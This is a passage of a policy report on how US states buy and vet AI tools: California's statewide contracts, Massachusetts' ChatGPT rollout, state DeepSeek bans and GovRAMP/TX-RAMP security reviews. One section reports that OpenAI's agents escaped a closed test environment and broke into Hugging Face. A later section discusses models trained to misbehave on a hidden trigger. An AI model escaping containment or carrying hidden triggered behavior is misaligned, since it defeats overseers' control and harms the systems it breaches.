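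The dates make this very unlikely. The Department of Technology posted the SITeS solicitation on December 12, 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed the order, according to BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025), a copy of the notice on a bid-tracking site. The department had amended the solicitation six times by February 2, often just to extend deadlines. The response deadline on the notice was March 31, the day after Newsom signed N-5-26.

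According to the department's notices, the contracts stem from a different order, N-30-25, which Newsom signed in 2025 to make government more efficient. Under that order, the department has been setting up shared contracts and a marketplace for business tools, including AI. In its announcement of the Anthropic deal, the Governor's Office wrote only that the partnership "supplements" the March order. The recommendations on certifications were not due until a month after the announcement.

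The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic, which the March order addresses, does not link the order to the deal either. According to The Next Web, Given told Politico that the designation "just didn't come up" in the negotiations. The best argument for a link is that the order also tells agencies to give employees access to vetted AI tools. The deal fits that instruction, but the department had been working on the deal since the previous year.

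### What vendors had to show

In the solicitation, the Department of Technology sought products with discounts negotiated in advance that would offer the "best overall security and costs", according to BidPulsar's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025). A summary by Starbridge (2025), another bid-tracking company, lists requirements for security, where vendors keep data, and proof that other customers have used the product. Neither description mentions error rates, bias tests or safety evaluations. Both are short, and the full technical requirements may include more.

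Prior customer use is the only requirement on Starbridge's list that bears on whether the product works. It is weak evidence, because customers buy plenty of software that performs badly. The requirement also favors established companies, since a new company with a more accurate tool may have few customers.

The state's general contract rules would add little testing. For low-risk uses, departments do not have to include the special provisions on accuracy and bias, and the standard AI terms mostly help the state after something has gone wrong. Unless the individual SITeS contracts go beyond these rules, a vendor could sell an assistant to every department for low-risk work without giving the state any test results.

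Newsom has said that agencies remain responsible for accuracy, and the state will evaluate deployments case by case under its AI policies, according to StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price*. For low-risk uses, however, the department that wants the tool evaluates the deployment.

This is a missed opportunity to ask for evidence, because under a shared contract one review of a model's test results could serve hundreds of buyers. Unlike in the call center trial, the state is also dealing directly with the models' developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are parties to these agreements, so a testing clause would bind them.

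OpenAI supported its announcement with an example from Minnesota, where linguists use ChatGPT to draft translations that they then check. Work that used to take weeks now takes less than 48 hours. A buyer would also want to know how many errors the linguists correct in each draft.

### Models through cloud contracts

Departments can also get models through the cloud contracts they use for storage and computing. The California Department of Technology renegotiated these contracts so that departments could add AI tools to their existing accounts. Its examples were Claude through Amazon and Meta's Llama through Microsoft.

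Each cloud company decides which models to host, so a department's choice of AI may depend on where it chose to store its files years earlier. The department could open an account with another provider to get a different model, but it would then have to connect its data to the second cloud and train staff to manage both. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own models, so they have a stake in which one the department chooses.

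California has tried to avoid committing to one vendor with Poppy, an assistant that state employees built and that gives users several companies' models through one service. It became available statewide on July 1, 2026, after a pilot with more than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments, according to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026). Departments can use it without choosing a vendor or carrying out a security review. Users can compare models side by side, and the price is $8 per user per month or a flat monthly rate of $7,500 to $50,000, according to a June notice also titled *Poppy* (2026).

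Running several models through a state service shifts the risk of errors to the agencies that use it. Under the California Department of Technology's *Terms of Service for Poppy* (2025), the department gives no warranty for other companies' models and accepts no liability for mistakes in the output, which the agency using Poppy has to check. The state's standard contract makes an outside vendor liable for hallucinations that harm the vendor's work for the state, so an agency could have a stronger claim over a bad answer if it bought the same model directly. Poppy's terms also bar users from entering health records, federal tax data and sensitive personal information, which limits the harm an error could do.

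| Route to a model in California | Published price | Models available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through SITeS | 50 percent off each seat | Anthropic's |
| ChatGPT Enterprise under the statewide deal | No platform fee, 50 percent off usage | OpenAI's |
| Poppy | $8 per user per month, or a flat monthly rate | Those the Department of Technology approves |
| Existing cloud contract | Billed like other cloud services | Those the cloud company hosts |

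Whoever controls a central list can also remove a company from it quickly. On February 27, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, announced it was removing Anthropic from its main contract schedule, after President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA reversed the decision after a court order on March 26. If California dropped a vendor from SITeS, the effect would be smaller, because departments could presumably still buy the product in other ways.

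### One assistant for a whole workforce

Massachusetts chose one assistant for its entire executive branch. On February 13, 2026, Governor Maura Healey announced that nearly 40,000 employees would get an assistant powered by ChatGPT, in phases (Massachusetts Governor's Office, *Governor Healey Announces Massachusetts to Become First State to Deploy ChatGPT*, 2026). The state had asked bidders for a secure chat tool for tasks such as drafting, summarizing, analyzing and translating, and told them it intended to reach every executive branch employee (solicitation on BidNet Direct). OpenAI then agreed to a contract to deploy ChatGPT at scale (Mass Insider, *Massachusetts Launches Enterprise AI Assistant Across State Government*, 2026).

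Healey's plan makes ChatGPT a much stronger default than a place on California's list would, though she did not announce that employees must use it. Every employee is due to get ChatGPT, and an agency that prefers Claude would have to justify paying for a second product.

The two approaches also give a state bargaining power at different times. A company that lost the Massachusetts contract lost the whole executive branch as a customer, so the state was in a strong position to demand test results before it signed. The state will have less power once thousands of employees depend on the product. California promises its vendors no sales, which gives them less reason to accept difficult terms, but its departments can more easily move to a competitor later.

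Other states have made narrower deals. Maryland reached an agreement with Anthropic in 2025 that let employees use Claude in work on child poverty and housing, StateScoop reported. In an earlier and much more cautious pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise, Pennsylvania officials barred workers from entering sensitive information and planned to add 100 licenses after the first feedback, according to ITPro's *Pennsylvania's OpenAI deal shows US authorities are flocking to generative AI*.

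### Discounts and lock-in

Low prices help vendors get into government offices quickly. In 2025, a federal purchasing official told reporters that the price of similar offers to federal agencies would speed up adoption, according to PYMNTS.

Low prices may not last. In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). The deal that took effect in October 2026 charges them for usage, at half price. GSA explained that the earlier offers had let agencies try the technology before committing to a long purchase, and that paying for use was the next step. OpenAI's national offer ends on December 31, 2028. Starbridge reported that the SITeS contracts were expected to last three years, with two optional one-year extensions. It is unclear what agencies will pay after these deals end.

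By then, switching may be hard, because staff will have learned one product, saved their prompts in it and perhaps connected it to their files. The free training and developer advice in the Anthropic deal are useful to agencies, but they also make it harder to leave. Switching would take more work for an agency that builds its own software on OpenAI's API, since it would have to adapt and retest the software for another model.

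California State University first gave campuses ChatGPT in 2025 and has since renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year, expanding coverage from 500,000 to 675,000 users, LAist reported. That is only about $19 per user per year. The university can cancel each year with notice, but it would then have to replace the tool or withdraw it from hundreds of thousands of people.

SITeS should reduce lock-in somewhat. OpenAI's terms require no minimum spending, so an agency can stop using ChatGPT without paying for unused seats. Agencies also have alternatives, since the California Department of Technology's *CDT Procurement Exchange*, an online catalogue of its statewide AI contracts, has listed six suppliers. Asking vendors to make saved prompts and other work easy to export would help more.

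### Buying from a company the state is suing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, eighteen days before the company announced its deal. The suit concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

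The lawsuit and the contract come from different parts of the government. Californians elect the attorney general separately from the governor, whose administration includes the Department of Technology. The suit also focuses on agents that OpenAI was testing, which pose different risks from an office assistant. A state that sued a company and immediately stopped buying from it would be punishing the company before a court had ruled.

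But the timing suggests that California is not using SITeS to regulate AI developers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI refused to provide full details of other incidents and answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted documents. As a buyer, the Department of Technology could have asked for such information without a subpoena. It could have required a history of serious incidents, and a promise to report new ones, before agreeing to the deal. The terms OpenAI announced concern price and ordering. The state may have negotiated other conditions, but neither it nor OpenAI has announced any.

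The proposals in N-5-26 would probably not have changed this. The order's clause on contractor responsibility applies only after a court has ruled against a company, and this case is still pending.

Several policy sources told Axios' *AI+ Government* that the March order would influence AI companies despite its weak legal force, because the companies all want to do business with California. They probably do, but the state also wants their products, at a low price and for as many employees as possible. The officials who run SITeS are supposed to make purchases faster and cheaper, and Tiffany Angulo, the deputy director for technology procurement, praised the Anthropic agreement in those terms in the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). These officials have little reason to delay a half-price offer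 until a vendor hands over its test results.

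## State bans on DeepSeek

California's statewide contracts make a few AI assistants easier for public employees to get. Since early 2025, many states have banned the chatbot made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from government devices and networks. The chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store in January 2025. Because it is free, purchasing rules could not keep employees from using it, so state officials relied on their control of devices and networks.

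Texas moved first, on January 31, 2025, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered state officials to add DeepSeek to the state's prohibited technologies list, which grew out of his 2022 ban on TikTok. He added two social media apps and three stock-trading apps at the same time, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York announced a ban on February 10, and Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia signed one the next day. Oregon did not need a governor's order; on February 12 its chief information security officer sent a memo telling all executive branch agencies to block DeepSeek immediately (Gherezgiher, 2025, *Blocking Access to DeepSeek AI on State Resources*).

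StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) listed 12 states by April 14, 2025, including Kansas, which banned it by statute. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*, published some months later, listed 17. That list included Pennsylvania, where only the Treasury Department had a ban, and left out Louisiana, whose governor signed an order that September. Removing Pennsylvania and adding Louisiana leaves 17 states with a ban covering most or all of the executive branch. MeriTalk SLG reported that Montana's attorney general banned DeepSeek only on his own department's devices. There seems to be no newer count, so the total in late 2026 may be higher.

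### How a ban works

When a governor or state IT office bans a product, agencies must keep it off their systems. After the Texas announcement, the Texas A&M University System began blocking web domains associated with DeepSeek across its networks. It also encouraged its member institutions to add firewall rules and block the app on devices they manage (McLarty, 2025, *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance*).

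Virginia Governor Youngkin's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) gave employees one day to uninstall the app and agencies one week to confirm in writing that they had complied. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policies, classes this as "public procurement blacklisting", although the order regulates what people use on state equipment and does not mention bids or contracts.

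State bans differ in how they treat contractors and personal phones. Texas bars employees and contractors from using listed apps on state devices and on personal devices they use for work. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Statewide Plan for Preventing Use of Prohibited Technology in State Agencies* requires agencies that let staff work on their own phones to consider how to prevent them from installing banned software. Virginia's ban covers contractors only when they use state equipment, but it prohibits everyone from reaching DeepSeek through state wireless networks. Virginia employees can still use the chatbot for personal business on their own phones over another network.

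Two Virginia universities interpreted Youngkin's order differently. George Mason University barred students from reaching DeepSeek over campus networks, even on their own devices (*DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks*, 2025). James Madison University decided that the order did not cover students and left DeepSeek accessible on its network, according to Bryan's *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Youngkin had allowed bodies outside the executive branch agencies to comply in whatever way suited their systems.

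New York's ban covers only the devices and networks that the state IT office manages, so it did not formally extend to the State University of New York. SUNY told its state-operated campuses to follow it anyway, with an exception for researchers who get written approval.

### The reasons and the evidence

The governors were most worried about where the data goes. DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). Louisiana Governor Jeff Landry's order added that Chinese cybersecurity and intelligence laws compel companies to share data with the authorities, the student newspaper The Vermilion reported (2025). This shows that Chinese officials could demand a US state's data and that the state could not stop them, though not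 that they have read any state's data.

Youngkin gave the most detailed evidence on security. His order cited four findings by journalists and security researchers:

- The app contained code capable of sending login information to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US bars from operating in the country.
- The iPhone version turned off a protection against sending unencrypted data.
- Researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed database with more than a million lines of sensitive information, including chat histories.
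- In tests by Cisco, the model failed to block any of the harmful prompts.

Only Cisco's finding is about the model itself, and the other three are about the app and how the company ran its service. The order included no results for other models, so it did not show that DeepSeek was easier to misuse than the chatbots Virginia still allowed.

The evidence of censorship was thinner at first. Hochul's announcement, as WRFA reported it, referred to "serious concerns" about surveillance and censorship without citing a source. In April 2025, a US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek manipulates its answers to fit the party's propaganda, and Landry relied on that report. Slanted answers would be a serious problem in teaching or policy research, but they would matter much less when an employee wants help with a spreadsheet.

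### The service and the model

DeepSeek offers a hosted service, an app and website that send each prompt to the company's own computers. It also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model, and the license allows companies to build products on it.

An American cloud company can run a DeepSeek model on its own servers without sending any prompts to China. The storage in China, the China Mobile code and the exposed database are problems with the hosted service, so they do not arise here. Any censorship or weak resistance to misuse that comes from the model's training would remain. Blocking DeepSeek's web addresses does not prevent this use, because the employee's computer connects only to the American company.

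Whether a ban covers this use depends on its wording:

| State | What the rule bars | Model run by a US cloud company | US vendor's product built on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Downloading the DeepSeek "application" | No | No |
| Virginia | The DeepSeek app and any other application that DeepSeek developed | Probably not | Probably not |
| Texas | Products of DeepSeek, as a listed developer | Probably | Unclear |
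| Oregon, since January 2026 | Anything that uses AI developed or owned by a listed company | Yes | Yes |

Whether Virginia's ban covers an American vendor's tool built on DeepSeek's weights depends on the word "application". The weights are a component of the tool, and the vendor developed the application. The order's introduction blurs the distinction between model and application by describing DeepSeek as both a large language model and a chatbot, but the ban itself refers only to applications.

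The Texas list gave only the company's name. McLarty noted that the state IT office had not clarified whether the ban covered the open-source model. The Texas A&M System presumed that it did and told its members to keep both the model and the app off their equipment. The Texas Department of Transportation later took a similar view in *Prohibited Technologies* (2026), which bars the "entire catalogs" of listed developers and of their subsidiaries and affiliates. An American vendor that uses DeepSeek's weights is neither a subsidiary nor an affiliate, and the document does not address banned models inside other companies' products.

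Oregon's rule originally covered only products that a listed vendor provided. House Bill 3936, passed in 2025, extended it to any hardware, software or service whose AI a listed vendor developed or owns (McSpaden, *HB 3936 A Staff Measure Summary*, 2025). DeepSeek had been on the list since February 2025. The ban also applies to systems that a contractor uses "to a significant extent" for state work (Oregon Enterprise Information Services, *Covered Products and Vendors*, 2025).

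The original bill was much broader and would have barred AI from any company incorporated in a foreign country, including French and Canadian developers as well as Chinese ones. Legislators replaced that wording with the existing vendor list. Many companies train published weights further on their own data, and Oregon's policy does not specify when the result stops being a model that DeepSeek developed.

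### Newer rules on foreign AI

In January 2026, Texas added 26 names to its list after a threat assessment by the Texas Cyber Command. They include Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun and Baidu, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). Several of these companies also publish model weights, so the uncertainty about products built on DeepSeek's model now extends to products built on theirs. The announcement did not include the assessment or a reason for each name. Texas also added the clothing retailer Shein and the battery maker CATL, which suggests that ties to China mattered more than anything specific to AI.

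Texas's House Bill 127, passed in 2025, is closer to an ordinary purchasing rule. It bars public colleges from signing or renewing contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software on a published list, which includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, according to the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers*. Because the law covers renewals, an earlier purchase does not entitle a college to keep a listed product.

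Louisiana's order bans free AI tools "created and operated by hostile foreign governments" in state agencies, schools and colleges, according to the Office of the Louisiana Governor. Read literally, the ban does not cover a DeepSeek model that an American company operates. But The Center Square reported that Governor Jeff Landry also ordered agencies to get approval from the state's chief information officer before using any AI, and that he paused new AI contracts until the state had security policies in place. The approval rule could stop a product that the ban does not cover.

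The federal government has since adopted wording as broad as Oregon's, in an order that does not bind states. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and third-party services that use its model, and banned them from buying either, according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

### The argument over banning by origin

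The main criticism of these bans is that states did not have to measure DeepSeek's accuracy, bias or security before imposing them, and that an American chatbot with the same faults can stay in use. Improving the model would not lift the bans, so they give the company no reason to improve it.

Defenders of the bans can reply that the risk comes from China's legal jurisdiction over the data. Even an accurate and secure chatbot would store state records where Chinese authorities could demand them. Testing the model would not reveal that problem, and a contract could not override Chinese law. This reply is convincing for the app and website.

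Concern about data leaving the country does not justify banning a model that runs on American servers, since the data stays in the United States. Such a ban needs a separate argument about the model's weights. Homeland Security offered one when it warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." A developer could in principle train a model to behave badly only when it meets a particular trigger, and ordinary testing could easily miss this. But the department described a possibility, and the state orders do not cite an example of hidden behavior in DeepSeek's weights. States could reasonably decide that even a small risk is not worth taking when a cheap substitute is available. Texas A&M, for instance, already offers its staff and students models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through its own service, according to Texas A&M University's *Cloud Services and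 Research*.

Some of the data risk is unrelated to China. Alongside its DeepSeek ban, SUNY told campuses not to let anyone enter sensitive information into any AI tool the campus had not authorized, giving ChatGPT and Copilot as examples. That rule protects the same records as the ban and applies equally to every company.

### What vendors build on

There seems to be no public evidence that a state ban led a vendor to replace a DeepSeek model in its product. Most of the early bans did not clearly cover such products, so vendors had little reason to change them. The states also do not appear to have published figures on how many of their employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot before the bans. Some government staff elsewhere had tried it, since the Pentagon blocked it after reports that employees were using it on Defense Department devices, according to BGR.

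Oregon is the best place to look for an effect on vendors. When its new policy took effect in January 2026, agencies had 30 days to report that they had removed all covered products or had a law enforcement or similar reason to keep one. If an agency dropped an American product because it contained DeepSeek's model, those reports might show it. The federal order will make any effect harder to trace, because a vendor that sells to both state and federal agencies could be responding to that order instead.

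Agencies also have to know which model a product contains. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge for the federal ban, and Oregon agencies face the same difficulty. Oregon's policy puts duties on agencies but does not require vendors to name the models inside their products, as California's retired disclosure form did.

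## Cloud security approval under GovRAMP and TX-RAMP

Oregon agencies have to find out which products contain a banned company's model. One place to look is the security review that many states require before they buy cloud products. GovRAMP, formerly StateRAMP, is a nonprofit that checks the security of cloud products so that many governments can rely on one review. Its program is based on FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies. In April 2026, GovRAMP (2026) named Oregon among 11 states that use its program. Texas runs a separate program called TX-RAMP.

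AI assistants usually run on a vendor's or cloud company's servers, so GovRAMP and TX-RAMP cover them. Several states now require approval before signing a cloud contract. An independent company must test products that handle more sensitive data, which California's AI forms do not require. But the testing is for security, and GovRAMP did not publish its AI disclosure form until July 2026.

### How a product gets approved

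The vendor first selects an impact level. Like the security rating in California's risk assessment, this level reflects how much harm a leak, altered data or an outage would cause. The levels are low, moderate and high, as in FedRAMP, and GovRAMP provides a tool that matches types of data to them, according to its *Security Assessment Framework* (2026).

The level determines which controls the product must meet. A control is a single security requirement, such as limiting who can open a record. GovRAMP takes its controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy safeguards. Full approval involves more than 300 controls. GovRAMP uses shorter lists for earlier stages, starting with the 40 controls that best protect against known methods of attack.

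For the higher statuses, the vendor hires an outside assessor to test the controls and collect evidence. The product also undergoes a penetration test, in which testers try to break into it. Assessors have some reason to be lenient because vendors pay them, so GovRAMP accepts only assessors accredited through the federal program, and its own program office checks their reports. A government sponsor must also approve the top status. If a vendor cannot find a sponsor, a GovRAMP committee of state, local and university officials can act as one.

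The table combines the control counts and fees in GovRAMP's *Security Program Pricing Overview* with North Carolina's rules on which data each status covers. The fees are yearly totals, listed separately for vendors with revenue under $1 million, from $1 million to $5 million, and over $5 million.

| Status | Controls | Who checks | Yearly GovRAMP fees | Data it covers in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
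| Security Snapshot (a score) | 40 | Program office | $1,500 / $3,000 / $4,000 | Public |
| Core | 60 | Program office | $10,500 / $14,500 / $22,500 | Internal, such as draft documents |
| Ready | 80 | Outside assessor and program office | $4,000 / $10,000 / $17,250, plus the assessor | Confidential, such as personnel records |
| Authorized | 300+ | Outside assessor, program office and sponsor | $5,000 / $12,500 / $21,000, plus the assessor | Restricted, such as tax and health records |

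A product can also be Provisionally Authorized if it meets the requirements for the top status except for a few problems the vendor can fix, or if it connects to a service that lacks its own approval.

Approval lasts 12 months at a time. Vendors with Ready or Authorized products must scan for vulnerabilities every month and report their progress in fixing known weaknesses. Vendors with Core products report quarterly. Once a year, an assessor retests about a third of an Authorized product's controls. GovRAMP can revoke the status of a vendor that doesn't meet these requirements, and the vendor then risks losing several state customers at once.

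### What North Carolina stopped asking vendors

North Carolina has applied GovRAMP requirements to new executive-branch cloud contracts since April 1, 2026. The status a product needs depends on the most sensitive data it will handle.

GovRAMP approval replaced most of the security paperwork agencies used to collect for vendor-hosted products. McCray and Pacyna (2026), in *Understanding GovRAMP From An Agency Procurement Overview*, told purchasing staff to stop collecting the state's vendor readiness assessment, a security questionnaire. Staff also no longer need audit reports such as a SOC 2, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security, or yearly requests for exceptions to the state's hosting standards. Instead, they confirm before awarding a contract that the vendor has the required GovRAMP status. The questionnaire still applies to products the state hosts itself, and security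 teams still examine any connection between a vendor's product and state systems.

The GovRAMP review gives agencies better evidence about security than their questionnaires did, because tests by an accredited assessor carry more weight than a vendor's own answers. But an agency could add a question about a particular use to its questionnaire, whereas the GovRAMP review is much the same for every buyer. An agency that wants to know how often a chatbot gives wrong answers now has to ask in the solicitation or the contract.

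Vendors had a year to adjust. Agencies could still sign a contract for a product that lacked the required status if the vendor agreed to reach Core within 12 months, Ready within 15 or Authorized within 21. Agencies could extend these periods by up to six months. From April 1, 2027, full compliance will be mandatory "without exception", according to *GovRAMP Adoption*, a page from the state IT office, NCDIT. Existing contracts must comply at renewal. It is unclear whether a vendor that signs in March 2027 will keep its full 21 months.

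Other states have similar rules on different timetables. Nevada's requirements have applied to new executive-branch cloud contracts since July 1, 2026, and many products need at least Core status, according to Route Fifty's *New state cloud rules are rewriting who can sell to government*. Indiana's policy covers cloud contracts signed, amended or renewed after October 14, 2025.

Georgia's requirements took effect for new contracts on October 1, 2026, and will become mandatory for every purchase with a cloud component on July 1, 2027. An existing contract must comply at its next renewal, extension or major modification. The Georgia Technology Authority's *GovRAMP Adoption* warns agencies that GovRAMP approval does not guarantee that they can use a product, because other technology, privacy and legal rules may still apply.

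Most evidence of results so far comes from the officials who run these programs. In a GovRAMP press release, Massachusetts's security chief credited the program with shorter reviews, and Utah's chief information officer said vendors' security documentation had improved since the state's requirements began in 2025. Neither gave figures. Better documentation is a change in vendors' behavior, but it may not mean that their products are more secure.

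### TX-RAMP and its provisional status

Texas has required certification for some cloud contracts since January 2022. The statute, quoted in TxDOT's *Information Security Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2026), bars state agencies from entering or renewing a covered contract unless the vendor shows that it complies. The rule also applies to public universities and community colleges, but not to cities, counties or school districts, according to Knox Systems' *What Is TX-RAMP?* (2026).

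The legislature left the detailed standards to a program manual, which officials can revise without a new law. A 2022 revision cut the number of controls for sensitive systems from 322 to 223, according to training slides from the state IT office (Texas DIR, 2022). The current law puts the Texas Cyber Command in charge of the program.

TX-RAMP has two levels. Level 1, for systems without confidential data, has 117 controls, and the vendor answers a questionnaire without having to hire an outside assessor. Level 2, for systems with confidential data, has 223 controls. Knox Systems reports that Texas charges no fee and has certified more than 2,000 cloud services. GovRAMP's list of verified products had about 135 entries when McCray and Pacyna trained North Carolina's purchasing staff. Texas has enforced its rule for longer, but its lower cost to vendors probably explains part of the difference.

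A vendor can also get provisional TX-RAMP certification by answering a shorter questionnaire, which lets agencies sign a contract before the full review. Texas's 2022 training slides warned that provisional status did not mean the state had vetted the product. During the provisional period, an agency therefore relies largely on the vendor's own answers.

Provisional status most likely now lasts 12 months, though sources disagree. Knox Systems gives that limit under version 4.0 of the GovRAMP program manual, which took effect on February 12, 2026. GovRAMP gave a limit of 18 months in a January 2026 presentation, citing version 3.1, and its page for Texas vendors still gave 18 months in August. The presentation predates the new manual, and the page is probably out of date. Knox sells help with federal authorization and has some interest in making vendors feel rushed, but it names the manual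 and its effective date.

The limit may not apply to every vendor. Under the older manual, a vendor enrolled in GovRAMP's Progressing Security Snapshot program, which reassesses a product every quarter, could keep provisional status in Texas indefinitely. GovRAMP still advertises this exemption, but it is unclear whether version 4.0 kept it.

GovRAMP's January presentation also showed that a product with Core status could qualify for TX-RAMP Level 2, although Core covers 60 controls and the Level 2 baseline has 223. Recognizing another program's approval saves vendors from repeating work, but here it also let some products reach Level 2 with far fewer checks.

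### Costs and small vendors

GovRAMP charges small companies lower fees, but those fees are a much larger share of their revenue. A vendor with $500,000 in yearly revenue pays $10,500 for Core, or 2.1 percent of revenue, while a vendor with $100 million pays $22,500, or about 0.02 percent.

These figures exclude the outside assessor for Ready and Authorized status, whose fee GovRAMP does not set, and the cost of fixing any problems the assessor finds. Knox Systems estimates that a traditional federal authorization costs more than $3.5 million and takes 12 to 36 months. Knox sells a cheaper route, so its estimate is probably high.

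Time may be a bigger obstacle than fees. In a guide for Oregon's vendors, GovRAMP (2026) estimates that a product needs 18 to 24 months to go from enrollment to Authorized status, although a checklist in the same guide gives 12 to 18. On the longer estimate, a company that enrolls in December 2026 would finish between June and December 2028. It could not win new North Carolina contracts involving tax or health records for more than a year after the state's grace period ends in April 2027.

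Many large competitors will not face this delay. North Carolina accepts an existing FedRAMP authorization under the current version of the NIST controls, but not one from FedRAMP's newer 20x pilot. GovRAMP also offers vendors with federal approval a fast track that requires no new audit. Consultant Colton Overcash warned in the Route Fifty commentary that without proportionate requirements and workable grace periods, such policies could reduce competition and favor the vendors best able to pay.

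GovRAMP lets a vendor go through one review instead of many. This helps a company that sells to ten states much more than a startup with a single state customer, which pays the full cost for one contract. Since April 2026, GovRAMP has also arranged discounts with assessors for vendors that have reached Core or completed the quarterly Snapshot program, according to GovRAMP's *Changelog*. A startup can build its product on an approved cloud platform and inherit some of the platform's controls, but it still needs a review of its own software.

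### What vendors disclose about AI

GovRAMP set up an AI Security Task Force of state officials and vendors to adapt its program to generative AI. The task force has produced two documents. The *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026) is a 37-item form that a vendor fills in for each product with AI features. *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026) is a guide for agencies on what to ask vendors before and after a purchase.

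| Topic | What the vendor reports on the addendum | What the guide adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | Which types of data the AI processes, whether customer data trains it, and how customers can opt out or have data deleted | How long the vendor keeps data, who protects it at each point, and how an agency can verify the protections |
| Outside models | Every external model or AI service, and whether it sends data outside the vendor's control | Who made the model and where it comes from |
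| Governance | Whether AI is on by default, and whether administrators can turn it off, see logs, or delay or reverse a model update | What actions the AI can take, whether a person must confirm them, and how much notice the vendor gives before changing a model |
| Known risks | One open question on risks and limitations | The same question, and whether the vendor has uploaded AI documents to GovRAMP |
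| Testing | Nothing | No direct question, but a suggestion to request the model card |

A model card is a developer's description of a model, often with test results. The guide suggests asking for existing documents, such as model cards or the vendor template from a coalition of public agencies hosted by the city of San José, instead of another form.

The addendum is more useful than California's retired disclosure form because an agency could check the answers to many of its questions, such as whether administrators can turn the AI off. It could also help Oregon find banned models, since vendors must list external ones. But it has no question about where a model came from. A vendor that downloaded DeepSeek's weights, trained them further and ran the result on its own servers might not consider the model external. The guide covers this case better, with a warning that an open-source model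 cut off from the internet may still derive from a foreign one.

Answers on the addendum can be very general. GovRAMP asks vendors to keep each one under 500 characters, or about 80 words, and a vendor could answer the question about risks with a sentence advising users to check the output. The form has no place for a signature. GovRAMP calls the form a starting point, and its *Document Library* describes it as no substitute for a full procurement or security assessment.

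GovRAMP also planned to treat adding generative AI to an approved product as a "significant change", which the vendor must report. Its *AI Security Task Force* page scheduled this for early 2026, along with a notation on the product lists to show which products contain AI. The notation appears to be in place, since the August guide tells agencies that the lists flag AI. In September, Route Fifty described the significant-change rule as requiring the vendor to notify GovRAMP and fill in the addendum. But GovRAMP does not seem to have published the wording, and its changelog had no entry for the rule by early August.

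Depending on the wording, a vendor might need permission before making a change or might only have to report it. GovRAMP has a form for significant change requests, but the task force called the AI rule a notification. FedRAMP has also moved toward notifications, which let vendors release features faster but give reviewers less chance to block those features.

### What security controls leave out

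Security controls apply to language models as they do to other software. Microsoft lists access control, encryption, and audit logging among the types of NIST controls that apply to the OpenAI models it hosts for government. An assessor can determine whether an outsider can read a user's chats, whether the service encrypts them, and whether it records who asked what.

These tests do not cover accuracy, which CDTFA's agreement with SymSoft dealt with separately. An assessor can confirm that the system logs every answer without checking whether the answers are correct. The controls also do not show whether a model rates job applicants differently by race or would help someone write malicious software. Measuring any of this requires test questions and a standard for judging the answers, and the addendum does not require vendors to provide either.

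The boundary is slightly blurred. Good logs let an agency find past errors. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* also argues for choosing controls against attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned data and inputs designed to mislead it. GovRAMP's task force is working on overlays, which adapt the NIST controls to AI, and planned to continue that work through the end of 2026. The overlays may eventually make assessors test for such attacks, but they would probably do less about wrong answers to ordinary questions.

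### A chatbot added to an approved product

A North Carolina agency might keep its personnel records in a cloud product with Ready status. The vendor might then add a chatbot that uses another company's language model to answer employees' questions about leave and benefits.

If the rule works as Route Fifty describes, the vendor notifies GovRAMP and fills in the addendum. The agency can then learn which model the chatbot uses and whether employees' questions leave the vendor's system, details it might never have learned from an ordinary software update. But the notice goes to GovRAMP, so the agency may have to check the product list for the AI flag or ask the vendor.

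A vendor's choice of AI model affects its product's security approval. Microsoft's service for government already has federal authorization at the high impact level, so a vendor that uses it can cite an existing review. A small AI company may have no approval. If a vendor using that company's model later applies for Authorized status, the connection to an unapproved service would limit the product to Provisionally Authorized, and the AI company would need at least a Security Snapshot. This probably pushes vendors toward models on the big cloud platforms, whether or not those models give better answers.

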